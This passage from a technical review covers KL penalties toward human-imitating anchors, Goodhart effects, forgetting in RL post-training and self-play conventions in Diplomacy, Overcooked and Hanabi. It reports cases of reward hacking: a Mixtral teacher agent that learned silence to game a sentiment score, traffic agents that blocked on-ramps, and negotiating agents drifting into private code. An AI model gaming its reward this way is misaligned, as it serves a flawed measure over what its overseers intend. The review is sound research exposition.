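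The policy earned almost no reward from a random start and never learned to collect logs reliably, which is normally the first step. It reached a reward of about 13 when it started from the clone, and 25 when the clone had extra training on videos of the game's opening minutes. This last policy made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games and collected diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 12% and 15% for human players given the same goal.

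These results depended on the penalty as well as the starting policy. When the team removed the penalty and kept the best starting policy, progress stalled after 100,000 games, and the policy collected only early items such as logs, planks and sticks. This was probably because the policy lost its cloned ability to make a wooden pickaxe, which had not yet brought any reward, while RL was still rewarding woodcutting. Because the experiment counted items and did not measure resemblance to people, it is evidence that a penalty can preserve useful skills, but not that it preserves human norms.

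### How much reward buys a rare action?

For a single decision, it is possible to work out exactly what a penalised learner should do. Let u(a) be the reward for action a, τ the anchor policy and λ the weight of the penalty. The learner π maximises

Σ π(a) × u(a) − λ × D(π ‖ τ).

Now define a policy π\* by

π\*(a) = τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u(a) = λ ln(π\*(a)/τ(a)) + λ ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

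λ ln Z − λ × D(π ‖ π\*).

The best policy is π\*, because the learner cannot change Z and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. This policy multiplies each human probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and the reward for B is 0.5 higher. With λ = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of B by e, or about 2.7, so the learner chooses B 23% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, and the learner chooses B 94% of the time.

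If people choose B only once in a million decisions, the same factor of 148 raises its probability to 0.015%. For the learner to choose B half the time at λ = 0.1, B's reward would have to exceed A's by 1.38, compared with 0.22 when people chose B 10% of the time. An action that is 100,000 times rarer therefore needs only about six times the reward advantage. An action with an anchor probability of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever its reward, but a typical neural network gives every available action some probability.

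### Which policy comes first?

The result changes if the anchor comes first in the divergence. Maximising Σ π(a) × u(a) − λ × D(τ ‖ π) gives

π(a) = λ × τ(a) / (c − u(a)),

with the constant c chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The table shows how often the best policy then chooses B, which still pays 0.5 more.

| How often people choose B | λ | Learner first, D(π ‖ τ) | Anchor first, D(τ ‖ π) |
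|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 23% | 32% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 94% | 82% |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 0.015% | 80% |

The anchor-first penalty increases when the learner drops common human actions, but it hardly depends on what the learner does instead. In the bottom row, A has fallen from nearly 100% to 20%. The penalty for this is 0.16, which is less than the extra reward of 0.4 from B. With the learner first, the penalty for the same policy would be 1.06, because the policy often does something that people almost never do.

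*SPACeR* and *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) both put the learner first in the KL term, unlike Cornelisse and colleagues. The human-likeness score in *SPACeR*'s reward is ln τ(a). By itself, that score would be highest for a car that always took the most common human action, whereas the KL term is lowest when the car matches the full distribution of human actions.

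Both driving systems also apply the penalty in situations that are absent from the recorded human driving. *SPACeR* describes this as an advantage over replayed logs, because the anchor can still give guidance there. But that guidance is only the clone's prediction of what people would do.

### Why a small KL budget can permit inhuman behaviour

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such guesses undermine the penalty. Suppose people never take a certain action, but their clone gives it a probability of 0.5% because its data doesn't rule the action out. A learner that copies the clone exactly has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from the people, so staying close to the clone doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. The clone is still good by the usual measure, since D(people ‖ clone) is only 0.005.

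Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about its demonstrators and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis might be that the demonstrators will always drive as they have so far. Another is that they will drive that way until some event that has never happened before, then maximise the reward. Both predict the same actions until the event occurs, so earlier data cannot change their relative weight. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.

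A learner can exploit this by waiting for the event and then switching to reward maximisation. The switch adds at most about Δ bits to the total divergence, however long the new behaviour lasts, because the imitator already assigns that behaviour some probability. The bound is smallest when the event and the reward are simple to describe. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

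The ideal imitator cannot be built, and the danger arises only if near-maximal reward is harmful and the learner is capable enough to find a way to get it. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation, with the original Mixtral playing the student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to an automatic classifier, on a scale from 0 to 1. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from the original Mixtral over a conversation at 10 or 20 *nats*, the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten nats is enough for the agent to always do something that the original Mixtral would do in about one in 22,000 conversations.

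With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored the empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because Mixtral readily continues a silence once it has started. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the original model's over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations would have a teacher who keeps ignoring a student like this, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model that imitates it.

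In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average divergence per word was lower, but the share of silent turns stayed the same or rose. A low average can hide a permanent change, so Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking the total divergence. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little. It also did not test one step of the argument, that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple.

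They would keep the KL penalty but change the anchor. If the penalty used total variation distance, which adds up the differences between probabilities, only reward-maximising actions would become more likely, even with a perfect anchor. Their proposed anchor is a pessimistic imitator, which would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator assigns it, and ask a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, any policy within a given KL limit of this imitator is guaranteed to be within the same limit of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

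### When the reward contains rare, enormous errors

The silent teacher exploited a modest flaw in its reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when errors in the reward can be huge. The measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of the outcome and X is the error. The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

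Suppose that under the anchor the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. A reward above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion runs. A learner that raises this chance to 1% gains about 10 or more in average reward, and its divergence from the anchor is only 0.15 nats. If it instead raises the chance of a reward above a million to 0.001%, it gains at least as much with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By aiming for ever rarer and larger rewards, it can make the divergence arbitrarily small without reducing the gain.

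This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of a reward above t is e^−t, both changes require a divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in general, a heavy-tailed reward allows policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily little divergence from the anchor. If the true value V is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can barely change its average, so such a policy is hardly better than the anchor and nearly all its apparent gain is error.

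They also prove that if the true value V and the error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value rise without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the result can fail even when the errors average out to zero. In one of their examples, the errors affect only outcomes of middling value. Selecting for very high measured reward then selects middling outcomes with large positive errors, and the true value does not improve.

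To see which case applies in practice, they tested two *reward models*, networks trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, including those for 16,000 texts from a chat model, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by only around 0.02. The search could have missed higher-scoring texts.

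The theorem shows that harmful low-divergence policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. The problem also doesn't arise when the reward is bounded, as it is for Cornelisse's cars, which receive +1 for reaching their goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. But capping a reward can create another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, which would have no incentive to avoid a huge loss if its reward were the same for all large losses.

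### Penalising the situations a policy reaches

A penalty on action probabilities can also be small at each step even when the changes add up to a large effect. Suppose an anchor steps left or right with equal probability, and a learner steps right 55% of the time. The divergence is only 0.005 nats per step, but after 1,000 steps the learner is on average 100 steps to the right of its starting point, a distance the anchor would rarely cover.

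*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares policies by their *occupancy measures* instead of their action probabilities. An occupancy measure records how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In the paper's example, a program controls the insulin of simulated diabetes patients, and the program's reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the action probabilities, but it moves the patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

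They start from a reward that is a reasonable stand-in for the true one as long as the policy behaves like the anchor. Formally, the two rewards have a correlation of r > 0 across the situations and actions in which the anchor finds itself. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( measured gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ).

Both gains are improvements over the anchor, in standard deviations of the relevant reward under the anchor. χ² (chi-squared) is the ratio of how often the learner does something to how often the anchor does it, averaged over everything the learner does, minus one. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a measured gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the lower limit falls to −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the anchor. The result assumes the learner never does anything the anchor would never do. A developer also has to estimate r, because the true reward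 is unknown.

Chi-squared divergence penalises making rare events more likely much more heavily than KL does. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion outcome to 1% adds only 0.15 nats to KL but about 100,000 to χ². Kwa and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to a KL penalty on occupancy measures, so applying the penalty to the situations a policy visits doesn't solve the heavy-tail problem unless the divergence measure changes too.

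Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on flawed rewards in several simulated tasks and scored them on the true reward. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| RL, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
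| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, RL did much worse than the anchor on every task. In the traffic task, the self-driving cars raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which kept the motorway clear but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. Every penalty prevented such a collapse, but on the pandemic and glucose tasks a penalty on actions brought no real improvement over the anchor. The table shows the best penalty weight for each method, chosen using the true reward, which a developer would not have.

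The chatbot task has no separate occupancy results because the two kinds of penalty are the same there. The task ends after the model writes one reply, so its actions determine the whole situation. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ as language models hold longer conversations and use tools. Occupancy penalties are harder to apply because training needs an extra network to estimate how the learner's visits differ from the anchor's.

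### How close does RL stay without a penalty?

With a different kind of reward, RL can stay close to its starting point without any penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared RL with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which is behaviour cloning on a new set of answers. The experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can in simulation. The only reward for RL was a success or failure signal. At the same level of success on the new task, the RL policies kept almost all their performance on unrelated tests, while the SFT policies lost a lot.

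Their explanation is that RL here is *on-policy*, meaning that it trains on answers the current policy produces. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcing whatever succeeds moves the model towards giving the two correct answers 75% and 25% of the time, a divergence of 0.22 nats from the start. Training on an SFT dataset that contains only the less common correct answer moves it towards the same success rate, but with a divergence of 1.61 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for success-or-failure rewards and under certain mathematical conditions, on-policy training converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest D(π ‖ start). They call this tendency RL's Razor.

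They then looked for a measure that predicts how much a policy forgets. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, the divergence between the original and new policies on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting when the original policy came first, and 93% when the new policy came first. Changes in the network's weights explained at most 58%. For the language models, the divergence with the original policy first explained 71%. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) notes that the theorem puts the new policy first, while measurements of forgetting often put the original first, and it gives a version of its analysis with the original first.

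Two further tests suggest that the answers used for training affect forgetting more than the algorithm does. In the digit experiment, SFT on labels chosen to be correct with the smallest possible divergence caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused about as much forgetting as RL. The comparison therefore shows that imitating an arbitrary new source can cause forgetting, but not that imitation itself does.

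### What RL still forgets

*RL Forgets!* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found more forgetting than the earlier work. It trained a model that handles images and text on five tasks in a row, including navigation, geometry and financial charts, using recent datasets that the model was unlikely to have seen before. The table gives the average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter version. GRPO and GSPO are common RL algorithms for language models.

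| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

RL forgot less than SFT but still lost a good deal. The KL penalty helped somewhat here, but it brought no consistent gain across the three model sizes and made new tasks harder to learn. Luo and colleagues attribute this to where the penalty applies. Training measures divergence on the current task, while forgetting depends on how behaviour has changed on earlier ones. They prove that the loss on an earlier task is at most

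B × √(H × D / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H the maximum length of an answer, and D the average divergence per word fragment, with the old policy first, on the earlier task. Divergence on the new task is a good substitute only if the two tasks are similar.

CPO limits changes to the network weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead had almost no effect. *CFA* (2026) addresses the same problem by storing the original model's outputs on a fixed set of content-free inputs and penalising departures from them.

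Forgetting can happen even when the tasks stay the same. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected the successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled, with everything else identical. The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. In one coding test, success rates ended an average of 12.4 percentage points below each problem's earlier best with the original order, and 4.3 points below it with shuffling.

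Policies forget skills during RL because a changing policy also changes its own training data. If a skill becomes so rare that the policy never uses it successfully, RL has nothing to reinforce and cannot bring it back. This matches the suspected loss of pickaxe-making in *Minecraft*. Mixing earlier successes back into the ordered training data reduced forgetting in all six comparisons.

### Do these findings contradict the limits?

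The optimistic and pessimistic results mostly concern different rewards, and the formula for the penalised optimum covers both. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, shrinking λ towards zero removes the failures and leaves the successful actions in their original proportions. RL's Razor predicts this policy. When one action has even a slightly higher reward than the rest, shrinking λ towards zero moves all the probability to that action. On the narrow road, if other drivers keep pulling over 80% of the time, always holding is the only optimal policy. It is therefore also the optimal policy closest to the human one, although it drops the human habit of giving way.

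The studies also measure different things. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a model could still do other tasks, but a policy can keep a skill it learned from humans and stop using it when something else earns more reward. Cohen's silent teacher might have passed tests like these while ignoring its student.

None of these results covers self-play, in which the reward for each action changes as the other players learn. Bakhtin and colleagues used self-play to train agents for *Diplomacy*. An agent that started from a human clone, with no penalty for departing from it, became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, while one penalised throughout training stayed accurate and also scored better.

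## Why does self-play end in conventions that people do not share?

Self-play rewards an agent for coordinating with copies of itself, and any convention that the copies share can earn that reward. This is harmless in a two-player zero-sum game, but where players must coordinate, an equilibrium policy is sure to work only with partners who play the same equilibrium. Human data can show which equilibrium people play. Several methods try to work without human data, and in small games some of them coordinate well with real people.

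### Why the zero-sum guarantee fails for partners

Suppose self-play finds an equilibrium in which player 1 uses policy x\*, player 2 uses y\*, and player 1 expects a score of v. By definition, player 2 cannot gain by switching to any other policy y:

u₂(x\*, y) ≤ u₂(x\*, y\*).

In a zero-sum game u₂ = −u₁, so the line becomes u₁(x\*, y) ≥ v. Player 1 can expect at least v against anyone, which in a balanced game means at least a draw, without knowing anything about people. (Real self-play only approximates an equilibrium, so trained attackers can still beat strong agents.) If both players receive the same reward, then u₂ = u₁ and the same line becomes u₁(x\*, y) ≤ v. A partner who plays differently then cannot raise the score above its self-play level and may lower it.

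*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a branch where it expects 3 points but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses a branch where it expects 8 points, but both players get 1 because its partner makes a mistake.

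A self-taught agent can fail to coordinate with a human partner who makes no mistakes. Suppose driving involved ten independent conventions, each with two equally good versions, such as keeping left or right. Self-play would settle each one by chance, so the agent would match all ten human conventions with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. On average it would match five. Two agents trained separately would match each other just as rarely, and more training would not help, because each agent already gets the highest possible score with its own copies.

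Human data helps so much here because little information is missing. If people follow their conventions consistently, one example of each would be enough to identify all ten. Real conventions are rarely independent or equally good, so the 1/1,024 figure is an illustration, not an estimate.

### Which convention does training settle on?

Suppose two approaching cars score 1 if both keep to their right or both keep to their left, and 0 otherwise. If a share p of cars keep right, then keeping right scores p on average and keeping left scores 1 − p, so training strengthens whichever habit is already more common. If training starts from random behavior, p is close to one half and chance decides which habit wins. If it starts from a clone of human drivers who keep right 80% of the time, it should reach the human convention. If only 52% of those drivers keep right, noise early in training could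 still tip the outcome to the left.

A KL penalty towards the human clone changes which outcomes are stable. With an anchor that keeps right 80% of the time, the penalised optimum from the previous section requires

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = ln( 0.8 / 0.2 ) + (2p − 1) / λ.

At λ = 0.5 this has one solution, in which cars keep right 96% of the time. At λ = 0.1 there is also a stable solution in which they keep right only once in about 5,500 encounters. This second solution disappears when λ rises above about 0.23. A strong enough penalty therefore leads to the human convention from any starting point, but with a weak one the outcome depends on where training begins.

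### Diplomacy from scratch

The board game Diplomacy provides the fullest test of this argument. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can attack, or it can support the move of another unit, including another player's, but the support counts only if it exactly matches the move. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they need some shared expectation about who attacks and who supports. The total score is fixed, but the two-player guarantee does not apply, because two players can gain together at a third's expense.

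*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA without human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ legal actions, so a policy network proposes a shortlist for each player. The algorithm computes an approximate equilibrium among the shortlisted actions, using a second network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. It also changes the orders of neighbouring units in promising actions and adds any better actions it finds to the shortlist. Both networks then learn from the equilibrium.

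This worked very well in a two-player version, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first, and averaged 87% of the available score, or 78% after a correction for luck.

In the seven-player game, the team placed one agent among six copies of another. If the two were equally strong, the single agent would average a seventh of the score, or 14.3%. DipNet imitates human play, and SearchBot adds a one-step search to networks trained on human games. The "human-start" agent used an algorithm similar to DORA's but began with networks trained on human games. Its developers also kept the human-trained shortlist fixed during training games and stopped training early.

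| Single agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5% | 2.2% |
| Human-start | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA and SearchBot each scored below parity when all the other players were copies of the other agent. A lone SearchBot scored 1.1% among six DORAs, though it should have done well if DORA were just the weaker agent. The two figures for DORA among DORAs come from training runs with different random seeds. Neither run had a better algorithm or better data, yet each did badly among copies of the other, which is the clearest sign in the table that the runs had settled on different conventions.

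The human-start agent did well among SearchBots and badly among DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the starting point affects which equilibrium the algorithm finds, and that some equilibria work far better than others with human-like players.

### Holding on to the human equilibrium

A human starting point was not enough. DNVI, the agent from the previous section that drifted from human play, began with human-trained networks but could change its shortlist freely. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) compared it with other agents in games among a mixed population of AI agents. DORA scored 13%, DNVI 15%, and the version with a fixed human shortlist 20%. Two versions of a new agent, Diplodocus, which stayed anchored to human play throughout training, scored 28% and 29%. All of these agents used the same network architecture.

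Diplodocus builds on *piKL*, a search algorithm that Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022. On each turn of the game, the search runs as follows:

1. The policy network proposes a shortlist of likely actions for every player.
2. Every player draws an action from its current probabilities.
3. For each shortlisted action a, the algorithm updates Q(a), the average reward that a would have earned against the other players' draws so far.
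4. It resets each player's probabilities in proportion to exp[ (Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ) ] and returns to step 2.

Here τ is the human anchor, and κ shrinks towards zero over the rounds. The probabilities therefore approach τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), the same form as the penalised optimum for a single decision. But Q(a) now depends on the other players, who are also penalised for leaving human play, so the search looks for actions that are good when everyone roughly follows human habits.

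*DiL-piKL* (distributional lambda piKL) replaces the single λ with several. In every round, each player draws λ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The lower the λ, the more readily the player departs from ordinary human play. Suppose people choose an action 10% of the time, and it raises the expected score by 0.005. Players with λ = 0.1 would choose it about 10% of the time, those with 0.01 about 15%, those with 0.001 about 94%, and those with 0.0001 almost always. The search therefore models players as choosing it 55% of the time on average.

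Diplodocus then chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001, so it can pursue the reward almost freely while it models the other players as human-like. On the first turn, it uses λ = 0.01 instead to make its openings more varied and closer to those of people. During training, DiL-piKL replaces DORA's equilibrium search, and the anchor stays fixed. The search is proven to converge only in two-player zero-sum games, so the evidence that it works with seven players is experimental.

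Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. One of the agents, BRBot, learned to maximise its score against models trained to imitate human players. Ranks come from an Elo model of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Agent | Use of human data | Average score | Rank |
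|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor throughout | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor throughout, weaker for some player types | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Cloned opponents | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins are one standard error, based on 50 games per agent. A contractor's mistake ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly separate it from BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The tournament is therefore fairly good evidence for using human data, but weak evidence for using it as an anchor instead of as a source of training partners.

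DORA's 13% is close to parity, which makes it an average player against people of mixed ability. The same method had beaten experts when there was only one opponent and nobody to cooperate with.

### Sharing a kitchen

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition, while Carroll and colleagues studied pure cooperation. They used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver soup for a shared reward. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and trained one clone on each half of the data. A reinforcement learning (RL) agent trained with one clone as its partner, and the other clone stood in for a person in tests.

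Three agents were trained with the same RL algorithm, so the main difference between them was the training partner. One trained with a clone of human play, one by self-play, and one among a population of other learning agents. The two trained without human data did extremely well with partners like themselves, but with a stand-in for a human they struggled to match even a plain clone. The agent trained with a cloned partner did much better with the stand-in.

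In a study with 60 people, each of whom played with only one type of agent, the agent trained with a clone again scored significantly higher overall. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Its advantage may have been smaller here because people, unlike the fixed stand-in, can learn an agent's habits and work around them.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data usually acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, during any given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while its human partner filled the bottom one.

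A cloned partner is also more erratic than a self-play partner, so the benefit might come from variety rather than from human behaviour. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because training with a population should also add variety, yet it did not help. But they suggested that self-play might work if a single agent were trained on many different kitchens, because it might have to learn more general ways of cooperating.

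### Hints and hidden meanings

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. They build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points to every matching card in a partner's hand. The game ends after three wrong plays, and under the usual research rules the team then scores zero.

Hints are scarce in the card game Hanabi, so good teams give them extra meaning. Carroll and colleagues cite self-taught agents that used "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the newest card was safe to play, a convention that no human partner would immediately understand.

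People also use conventions that give hints more than their literal meaning. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated the literal risk of each play, which is the chance that it would fail if the player knew only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. In games between people from an online Hanabi community, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal risk predicted. When people played with three hand-built AI agents, the literal risk of their plays was similar with every agent, between 38% and 41%, but the actual failure rate ranged from 14.4% to 34.4%. The gap between literal risk and actual failure was larger with the two agents that chose hints by reasoning about intentions. People took similar risks with the agent whose hints carried less implied meaning, and failed more often.

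Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, tested whether RL preserves such conventions. They started from a Hanabi clone that predicted 67% of human moves and trained several copies with self-play, changing only the weight of the KL penalty. The agent trained without a penalty predicted only 33% of human moves. It scored better when paired with itself than the clone did, but coordinated badly with the clone. With a weight of 0.20, accuracy was still 63%, and play also improved. This experiment isolates the effect of the penalty much better than the Diplomacy comparisons do.

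### When the convention is a language

Language is also a convention. Bakhtin and colleagues call it the clearest example of their argument, because an agent that learned to communicate only through self-play would almost certainly not speak English.

Agents that first learn English from people can drift away from it when they train together. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues trained agents to bargain over a few objects that each side valued differently. The agents first imitated human negotiations, then used RL to get better deals. When both agents learned at the same time, their messages diverged from human language. The reward depended only on the deal, so a private code that both agents understood would earn the same reward as English. Lewis and colleagues therefore kept one agent fixed after it had learned to imitate people, and used RL only on the other, which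 they also regularly trained on the human dialogues.

Later work called the problem *language drift*. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela studied two agents that translated from French to German by way of English and were rewarded only for the German. Scoring the English with a language model helped keep it fluent, but fluent English can still carry the wrong meaning, so the researchers also required it to match a picture. This helped preserve what the words referred to.

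Yuchen Lu and colleagues used repeated imitation in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020). They trained one copy of a model with RL, had a fresh copy of the original model imitate its outputs, and then used the imitating copy to start the next round. All three remedies keep some link to human language, through data, a picture or a pretrained model.

### Can an agent prepare for people without human data?

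Researchers in *zero-shot coordination* train agents to work with partners they have not trained with. Three of their main methods need no human data, and each deals with arbitrary conventions differently.

*Other-play* prevents an agent from relying on interchangeable labels. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020, give an example with ten levers. Two players score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers look alike and are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but separately trained agents would rarely choose the same one. Other-play shuffles the nine identical levers between the players during training, so players who try to agree on one of them match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The agent therefore learns to choose the tenth lever and score 0.9. In Hanabi, the method shuffles the colours, which makes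 a code like "red means play your newest card" useless. Developers who use the method have to specify which labels are interchangeable.

In *Off-belief learning*, the level 1 agent learns to interpret past moves as if a random player had made them, so it takes a hint to mean only what the rules say it means. The level 2 agent interprets moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, and so on. Each level can add conventions, but only ones that build on the level below.

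*Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP) trains an agent with a variety of partners. Developers first train many self-play agents from different random starts and keep copies from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all of these frozen copies, which differ in their conventions and levels of skill.

Dizdarević and colleagues compared these methods in two-player Hanabi. In place of human test partners, they used policies cloned from about 100,000 human games and then improved with penalised RL. Scores are averages out of 25.

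| Agent | Human games used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| RL with a cloned partner | About 100,000 | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| RL with a cloned partner | 1,000 | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| Clone, then RL with a KL penalty | 1,000 | 12.76 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Clone alone | 1,000 | 2.12 |

Off-belief learning did better than every method that had only 1,000 human games, but worse than RL with a partner cloned from the full dataset. Here, a good method for avoiding private codes helped more than a small amount of human data. However, the agents also differed in network design and training, so the table does not isolate the effect of human data. Other-play's median score was 19, far above its average, which suggests that many games went well while others failed early.

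Off-belief learning may do well because some human conventions follow from the rules. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, found that agents trained with level 5 off-belief learning, without human data, treat a colour hint as a signal to play the card, as people do. For both groups, plays made straight after such a hint failed about 40 percentage points less often than expected from the literal information.

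The level 5 agents did not learn every human convention. In a *finesse*, a player hints about one card to get their partner to play a different one. Fukushima and Puphal looked at cases where a person received a colour hint about one card and immediately played another card that had never been hinted at. These plays would be expected to fail 69.6% of the time, but they failed 5.7% of the time. The level 5 agents rarely made such plays and gained little from them. The people in these games belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players might be closer to the agents.

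### How these methods do with real people

Tests with stand-ins for human players can overrate or underrate a method, and results with real players are more mixed. Fukushima and colleagues report that in the original tests, other-play agents scored higher with people than self-play agents did. They also cite a 2021 study by Ho Chit Siu and colleagues, in which people preferred a rule-based Hanabi partner to an other-play agent trained with RL, although the scores were similar.

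FCP has stronger support. D. J. Strouse and colleagues introduced it in 2021 and had people play *Overcooked* with FCP agents, self-play agents, and agents trained with a human clone, the method that had performed best in Carroll's study. FCP agents scored higher than both of the others, and people preferred them. This is direct evidence that a good partner can be trained without human data, at least in a small kitchen where a population of agents can cover most of what people might do.

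FCP's training partners do not represent every kind of human partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to make tomato soup. The FCP agent ignores this plan and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. Its training partners had all tried to maximise the same reward, so they differed in skill and habits, but none preferred tomatoes regardless of reward.

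Newer methods make the training partners more varied or the agent more adaptable. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi, which trains with partners chosen for their different conventions, beat the average score of people paired with an expert human. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), an agent that predicts its partner's intentions averaged 476 points with 66 people. Two earlier methods averaged 356 and 370, and 73% of the players ranked the new agent first.

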